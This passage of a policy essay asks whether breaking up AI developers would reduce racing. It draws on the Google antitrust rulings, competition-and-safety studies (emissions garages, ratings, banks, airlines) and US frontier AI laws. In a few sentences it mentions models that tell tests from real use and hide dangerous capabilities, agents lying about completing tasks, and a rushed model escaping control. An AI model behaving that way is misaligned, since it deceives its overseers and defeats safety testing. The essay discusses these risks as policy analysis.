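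Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, seems to have wanted something similar. After Google bought DeepMind, he spent several years trying to spin it off or secure its independence. People who knew about the effort have said he believed a laboratory could develop AI responsibly only if it was detached from Google's profit motive.

But an independent DeepMind would need profits of its own. Suppose selling access to its models covers a quarter of its spending. While Google pays the rest from its advertising income, DeepMind can justify its budget by gradually improving search and phones. Once it is independent, it has to find that money elsewhere, and releasing a better model than OpenAI's is an obvious way to attract customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company and both are at the frontier, so independence does not make a laboratory slow.

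Google would also be unlikely to give up on AI. It ran two major laboratories until 2023 and could build a new one from the staff and chips it kept. The separation would then have the same result as splitting a developer in two. A court could prevent this by forbidding Google to train frontier models for some years. The government requested a similar rule in the search case, where it wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and not release another browser without the court's approval.

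In July 2026 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three weeks later he stepped aside. Fortune reports that his successor answers to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Google's control therefore looks tighter, which strengthens the case that DeepMind is under pressure from its parent. But anyone who supported a spin-off because they trusted Hassabis to run it carefully now has less reason to support one.

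A spin-off would probably reduce racing only if Google could not rebuild its laboratory and DeepMind had funding that did not depend on being first. A court order would not by itself ensure either condition.

### What the courts did with Google

Two US federal judges recently considered breaking up Google. Both found that the company held illegal monopolies, but neither split it (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

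The search case concerned contracts in which Google paid phone makers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, which carries about 20% of US searches. The US District Court for the District of Columbia refused in 2025. Judge Mehta found that the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail, or that Google's dominance came from the illegal contracts rather than a better product. Google's ownership of Chrome was not itself a violation, and more than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States.

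He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies on Google's data storage, security systems and engineers, and he doubted a buyer could replace them without making the browser worse.

Despite Hendrix's title, Mehta did not cite competition from AI as a reason for letting Google keep Chrome. It mattered more to two other decisions. He let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because AI companies had raised so much money that they might be able to compete for those deals. He also refused to stop Google from favouring its own AI products, since Meta, Microsoft and xAI did the same. But he rejected Google's argument that AI had already made search competitive, and he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app.

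In the second case, about the technology for buying and selling online ads, AI seems to have counted more directly against a break-up. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported that Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered changes to the business on 2 September 2026, but no sale. She called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

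*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes why Judge Brinkema rejected a break-up. She thought it would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could do the same job. She faulted the government for not having found a buyer, and she considered that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. The US Department of Justice had argued instead that advances in AI would probably strengthen Google's advantages.

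The government also had trouble contradicting Google about Google's own systems. In its closing brief, Google pointed out that the government's main technical expert had admitted Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, whom Hendrix interviewed, blames the enforcers for not recruiting enough engineers. He also asks why separating the software should take so long if AI is as good at rewriting code as Google advertises.

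Both rulings suggest that a court would be very reluctant to split up an AI developer. Chrome is at least a distinct product, whereas a developer may have one research team, one body of code and one set of data centres serving everything it sells. Mehta cited an earlier appeals court's remark that judges have avoided dissolving such unified companies partly because it is so difficult. Courts more readily undo acquisitions, so DeepMind would be somewhat easier to separate legally, although Google has since mixed its staff with Google Brain's.

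Mehta rejected several proposals because they did not match what Google had done wrong, so a judge who followed his reasoning might refuse to add general safety rules to an antitrust order. But he also considered the harm a remedy could do to others, and he rejected a ban on payments partly because it might put the maker of the Firefox browser out of business. A developer could similarly argue that a split would endanger the public, and a judge who agreed could refuse the split or attach safety conditions to it.

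### Antitrust time and AI time

| Case | Complaint | Remedy agreed or ordered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7 years 1 month, and 2 more years to carry out the split |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months |

At the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, the cost of training a model of a given quality would fall about 40-fold during a case as long as the advertising case, and more than 150-fold during one as long as the search case.

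In the search case, the evidence about AI changed between the trial and the remedies hearing. No witness at the autumn 2023 trial testified that AI chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, but when the remedies hearing opened in April 2025, the first witness treated them as central to the case.

A case against an AI developer could go out of date in the same way. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the US market for AI chatbots in December 2024. If the government had sued OpenAI that month and the case had moved as fast as the advertising one, a judge would choose a remedy in July 2028. By December 2026 Anthropic and Google were already selling models close to OpenAI's best. Market share and technical lead are different things, but a court could easily end up splitting a company that no longer led. Splitting one of several rivals is less dangerous than splitting a monopolist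 in most of the models described earlier.

The delay could also have the opposite effect. If a developer's models were doing much of its research, it might pull far ahead during the litigation, and the order might arrive after it had built the systems that most needed testing. Appeals would lengthen the delay. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* reported that Brinkema observed during the advertising case that rules on conduct could take effect while an appeal was pending, but that a forced sale would probably be harder to enforce. AT&T's split went ahead on a fixed date largely because the company had agreed to it.

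## What competition and regulation did to safety in lawful industries

Any companies a court created by dividing an AI developer would still have regulators to answer to and reputations to lose. Criminal groups have nothing quite like either, so lawful industries are a useful check on the comparison with them. Researchers have measured what competition did to safety in several lawful industries, and the results range from clear harm to clear benefit. Most of the results roughly fit a pattern in which competition tends to erode safety when customers do not want it or cannot see it, and to support it when they can see it and would leave without it.

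### Garages that sell a pass

Most cars in New York State must pass an emissions test at a private garage licensed by the state. The state also fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete on price. The driver of a faulty car wants a pass, and a dishonest mechanic can provide one by erasing the car's stored fault codes just before the test. This saves the driver a repair bill but leaves other people breathing the car's exhaust.

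*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York stations between 2007 and 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase means about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Garages had a reason to be lenient, because drivers who failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

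Other results point to competition, rather than cleaner cars in crowded neighbourhoods, as the explanation. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was also larger for cars whose results were easiest to fake. Competition increased leniency more at new stations than at established ones, perhaps because new stations had few regular customers. The companies formed by breaking up an AI developer would be new but would inherit its customers, so they would only partly share that problem.

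In Chile the effect was much larger, probably because many of its local markets started with little or no competition. The government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each market, and between 2015 and 2024 it let more firms into 13 of them. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compared the same cars at the same stations before and after a new firm entered. Among cars more than ten years old, the pass rate for smog checks rose from about 90% to 95%, which halved rejections. The increase began about six months before the new competitor opened.

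Most of the change came when a monopoly became a duopoly, and further competitors added little. That may explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of rivals.

The theory behind the Chilean study resembles a break-up quite closely, because it holds the number of inspection lines constant and changes only how many firms own them. Two firms divide the same pool of drivers whether both are honest or both cheat, and cheating puts each firm's licence at risk, so both would be better off if neither cheated. They cheat anyway, much as two AI developers might both skip a month of tests that each would rather run. However, the evidence comes from new firms entering the market, not from existing firms being split up. The estimates also become smaller and less certain when Barahona and colleagues do not allow for each station's own trend over time.

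The same stations check brakes and other safety equipment, and the pass rate for those checks also rose by about 5 percentage points. The researchers found no increase in road accidents, but fine-particle pollution rose by about 20%. The pollution estimate is imprecise and comes from seven markets, and the increase faded after two years. The researchers suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and either repair them or drive more carefully. Few drivers worry about their own exhaust. Accidents have many causes, so the data could have missed a small effect, but the contrast is what one would expect if customers look after their own safety better than other people's.

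### Less to lose by taking risks

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate its risk of default and wants a favorable rating. The investors who use the rating need it to be accurate, but they don't pay for it.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings for decades, but a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch gained more market share, and that their ratings became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2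 times where Fitch's share was high.

One explanation Becker and Milbourn favor is that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects years of profit from it, and a new competitor reduces those profits.

The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. This is more direct evidence against the claim that ratings rose than against the claim that they predicted defaults less well. The evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that ratings from the two big agencies were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

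The same logic about future profits is clearer in banking. Suppose a bank expects future profits worth 100, and a riskier set of loans would earn it an extra 8 this year but carry a 10% chance of bankruptcy. The expected loss is 10, so the bank declines the loans. If competition halves its future profits to 50, the expected loss falls to 5 and the bank makes them. A successor company worth half as much as its parent would face the same temptation.

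US states once kept out banks from other states, and they dropped these barriers at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used distance to work out which banks faced the most new competition. When California admitted Arizona's banks, for example, a bank in San Diego gained more potential competitors than one in northern California. Across 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995, going from fairly low to fairly high competition raised two measures of risk by about 50% each: how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, and how far it fell on the worst days of the year.

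Thinner profits can also make share prices swing more, even without reckless lending. But Jiang and colleagues found that the banks' behaviour changed too. They earned more from activities other than lending and lent more to customers they did not know. Earlier research had found that opening these markets reduced bad loans, which suggests the opposite conclusion. Jiang and colleagues doubt it, because whatever led a state to open its market might also have affected its banks. They also note that their own previous work found that competition made banks less likely to manipulate their accounts.

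### Airlines and hospitals

Air travel is the best-known case in which competition increased and safety did not suffer. In 1978, the United States began letting airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Many people feared that airlines would skimp on maintenance. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed the evidence and found that accident rates kept falling in line with the earlier trend. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight dropped from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which less maintenance should have made more common, fell by 71%.

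The new airlines' safety is harder to judge. Their passengers had a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on a flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines, but the higher figure comes from one fatal accident at each of three small companies. Most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found that the new airlines were no worse than established ones.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines and unclear among the largest. If the same holds for AI, a break-up is more worrying if it leaves the two successors short of money. Rose says the finding alone is not evidence for or against deregulation, since that also depends on how deregulation affected profits.

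Airlines do not fit the simple pattern well. Passengers care a great deal about safety, but they cannot inspect an engine, and they react surprisingly little to crashes. Before deregulation, a fatal accident had almost no effect on demand for the airline involved. After deregulation, the airline lost perhaps 10 to 15% of one month's traffic in total, and even that estimate is barely statistically significant. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the travellers who booked in the next two weeks avoided that type of plane, but bookings were nearly back to normal within eight weeks.

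So fear of losing passengers probably does not explain why flying stayed safe. Regulation is a more likely explanation, because the government deregulated fares and routes but kept its safety rules. In 1978 it also tightened the safety rules for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, by requiring better training, maintenance and equipment. Deaths per million passengers on those airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. This is a before-and-after comparison, so newer planes may explain some of the improvement.

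English hospitals are a better example of competition improving safety directly. After the National Health Service let patients choose where to go for treatment, heart attack patients were more likely to survive at hospitals with many competitors nearby. The American Economic Association (2016) reports a gap of 2.3 percentage points between hospitals with the most and the least competition. The government set prices, so hospitals could compete for patients only on quality. Researchers found that in the 1990s, when English hospitals also competed on price, more competition was associated with more deaths. AI developers compete on both price and quality, which makes the result under fixed prices less encouraging for AI safety.

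### A race to publish

Unlike these companies, structural biologists are often trying to be first. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. They used each protein's known characteristics to predict how many citations its structure would attract, and compared the most promising proteins with the least promising.

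Scientists finished the most promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large drop compared with the normal spread of scores. Important proteins may also be harder to work out, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the relationship was weaker among government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the database and who cared less about being first. In a survey experiment, researchers also said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks if a project was very competitive.

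This case is closer to that of two successor companies than the car and airline studies are, because each team works in secret and does not know how far its rivals have got. Other scientists eventually redid most of the poor structures, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. If a rushed AI model escapes its developer's control, though, the mistake may be impossible to correct.

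### Whose safety does an AI customer buy?

Much of what people call AI safety protects customers, who can switch to another developer if an AI agent deletes their files or leaks their data. For such harms, AI developers are more like the English hospitals, and having more developers would probably help.

Other harms, such as those from a biological weapon made with a model's help, fall mainly on people who are not the developer's customers. Some customers would even prefer less protection. A chemist may switch to a developer with looser filters if a model refuses to answer a harmless question, just as a driver may switch to a garage with looser tests. Customers also cannot tell whether the safety team had three months or three weeks to test a model.

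Even the developer may not know how safe its model is, which makes the problem worse than in car emissions testing, where a garage that cheats knows it is cheating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

The two kinds of safety overlap to some extent. Customers dislike an AI agent that lies about whether it finished a task, and training it to be honest might also make it less likely to deceive its developer about something important. Companies competing for customers would then fund some research that protects everyone. But customers can reward only the good behaviour they see. A model that behaves well in everyday work but badly when the stakes are very high would satisfy them until it was too late to prevent the harm.

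For the risks that matter most, frontier AI looks more like emissions testing than hospital care. One difference is that a garage that passes polluting cars suffers little from the smog, while an AI catastrophe could also destroy the developer that caused it.

### Would binding rules be enough?

Choi and colleagues suggest that governments have few ways to reduce the advantage of releasing first, and that this strengthens the case for regulating releases directly. The commuter airlines are an encouraging precedent, but the car inspections are a warning, because every lenient pass broke an existing rule. New York's regulators audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licences.

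Stricter limits help little if inspectors want to please the people they inspect. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Barahona and colleagues argue that harsher penalties would not solve the problem in Chile, where a firm can already lose its licence. They propose giving each area a single inspection company, chosen by auction, or assigning each driver to a particular station.

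Three American states now have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

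These laws mostly require developers to write down and disclose their precautions. They would not stop a successor company from cutting its testing from three months to three weeks. Under SB 53, it could change its framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publicity might embarrass the company, but travellers went back to the DC-10 within weeks, which suggests the embarrassment would not last.

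Audits could do more, depending on who chooses the auditor. If each developer hires its own, auditors will compete for clients as garages compete for drivers, and a company that dislikes one report can look for a more lenient auditor the next year. The voluntary White House accord has the same weakness. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a common fund.

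Congress had passed none of the stronger bills before it by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
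| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of these, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem that a break-up would create. Liability to third parties would make a developer pay for some of the harm that its customers ignore, although no company could pay for a true catastrophe. A limit on the growth of capabilities would bind both successors, so neither would fall behind the other by complying. Approval before release would remove much of the reward for skimping on tests, but it might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if the break-up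 came first, the successors would compete without them for a time.

### A successor below the threshold

Laws of this kind usually apply only to large developers, and a break-up makes companies smaller. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York also sets its threshold at $500 million.

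The $500 million revenue threshold is not much of a problem for the biggest companies if they are split evenly. A developer with $13 billion in revenue could be divided into ten equal parts, and each would still be covered. An uneven split is riskier. If a court separated a research laboratory from the business that sells its models, the laboratory might build the most advanced models in the country while earning too little to be covered. The words "previous calendar year" could also leave a new company uncovered, because a company created in June has no revenue of its own from the year before. A judge might count its share of the parent's revenue, but its lawyers could argue against this during the months when the temptation to rush was greatest.

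The computing threshold is a more serious weakness. Suppose the parent trained its last model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A successor with half the chips, training a new model for the same length of time, would use 0.8 × 10²⁶ and stay below the threshold of 10²⁶. SB 53 would probably still apply if the successor kept improving the inherited model instead, because the law counts the original training as well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. So a successor could plausibly build a leading model from scratch without crossing the threshold.

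This is easy to fix in advance. The break-up order or the statute could treat each successor as a large frontier developer for several years, whatever its size. But a judge concerned mainly with prices and market shares might not think of it.

### Who weakens the rules

Supporters of break-ups can reasonably argue that regulation won't make a dominant company safe if the company is powerful enough to weaken it, as it may be. Narechania and Sitaraman's worry about political influence applies here, and so does the arithmetic of the hazard externality. A large company has more reason to protect its industry's reputation, but it also has more reason to fight its industry's rules, because it gets a larger share of the savings when they are weakened. Suppose a weaker safety law would save the industry 30 and lobbying for it costs 20. A monopolist would gain 10 by lobbying, but each of four equal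 companies would save only 7.5, so none of them would pay for the campaign alone.

There is some evidence that lobbying weakens AI safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and the final version cut that maximum to $1 million. Neither case proves that lobbying changed the outcome, since both governors had other reasons to worry about driving away a valuable industry.

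Large companies can also agree to do less than they could to protect the public. Diesel cars need a tank of fluid to clean their exhaust, and a bigger tank takes up boot space that buyers want for luggage. Three German carmakers agreed in meetings and emails to use small tanks, which meant more pollution. Buyers could not see the extra pollution when they compared cars, so this was another case of hidden safety, but here the companies harmed the public by cooperating instead of competing. Barahona and colleagues cite research on carmakers suggesting that breaking a rule is less risky when several companies do it together, because they share the blame.

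However, companies do not have to be dominant to lobby. Start-ups and venture capital firms also campaigned against SB 1047. In 2023 Mistral, a start-up then only months old, helped persuade the French government to oppose binding European rules on models like Mistral's. Small companies can share the cost of a campaign through a trade association, and politicians may find them more sympathetic than a monopolist. Big companies also sometimes support regulation. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

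A break-up might therefore make strong safety rules somewhat easier to pass, but the successors could still lobby together, and they could now argue that rules written for a dominant company are too burdensome for one half its size. Regulation can also limit the harm from competition without ending the competition. The study of government bond ratings found that pressure from regulators made the agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to gain market share. But that pressure has to exist when the competition begins, and most of the American rules that would slow an AI developer down are still bills.
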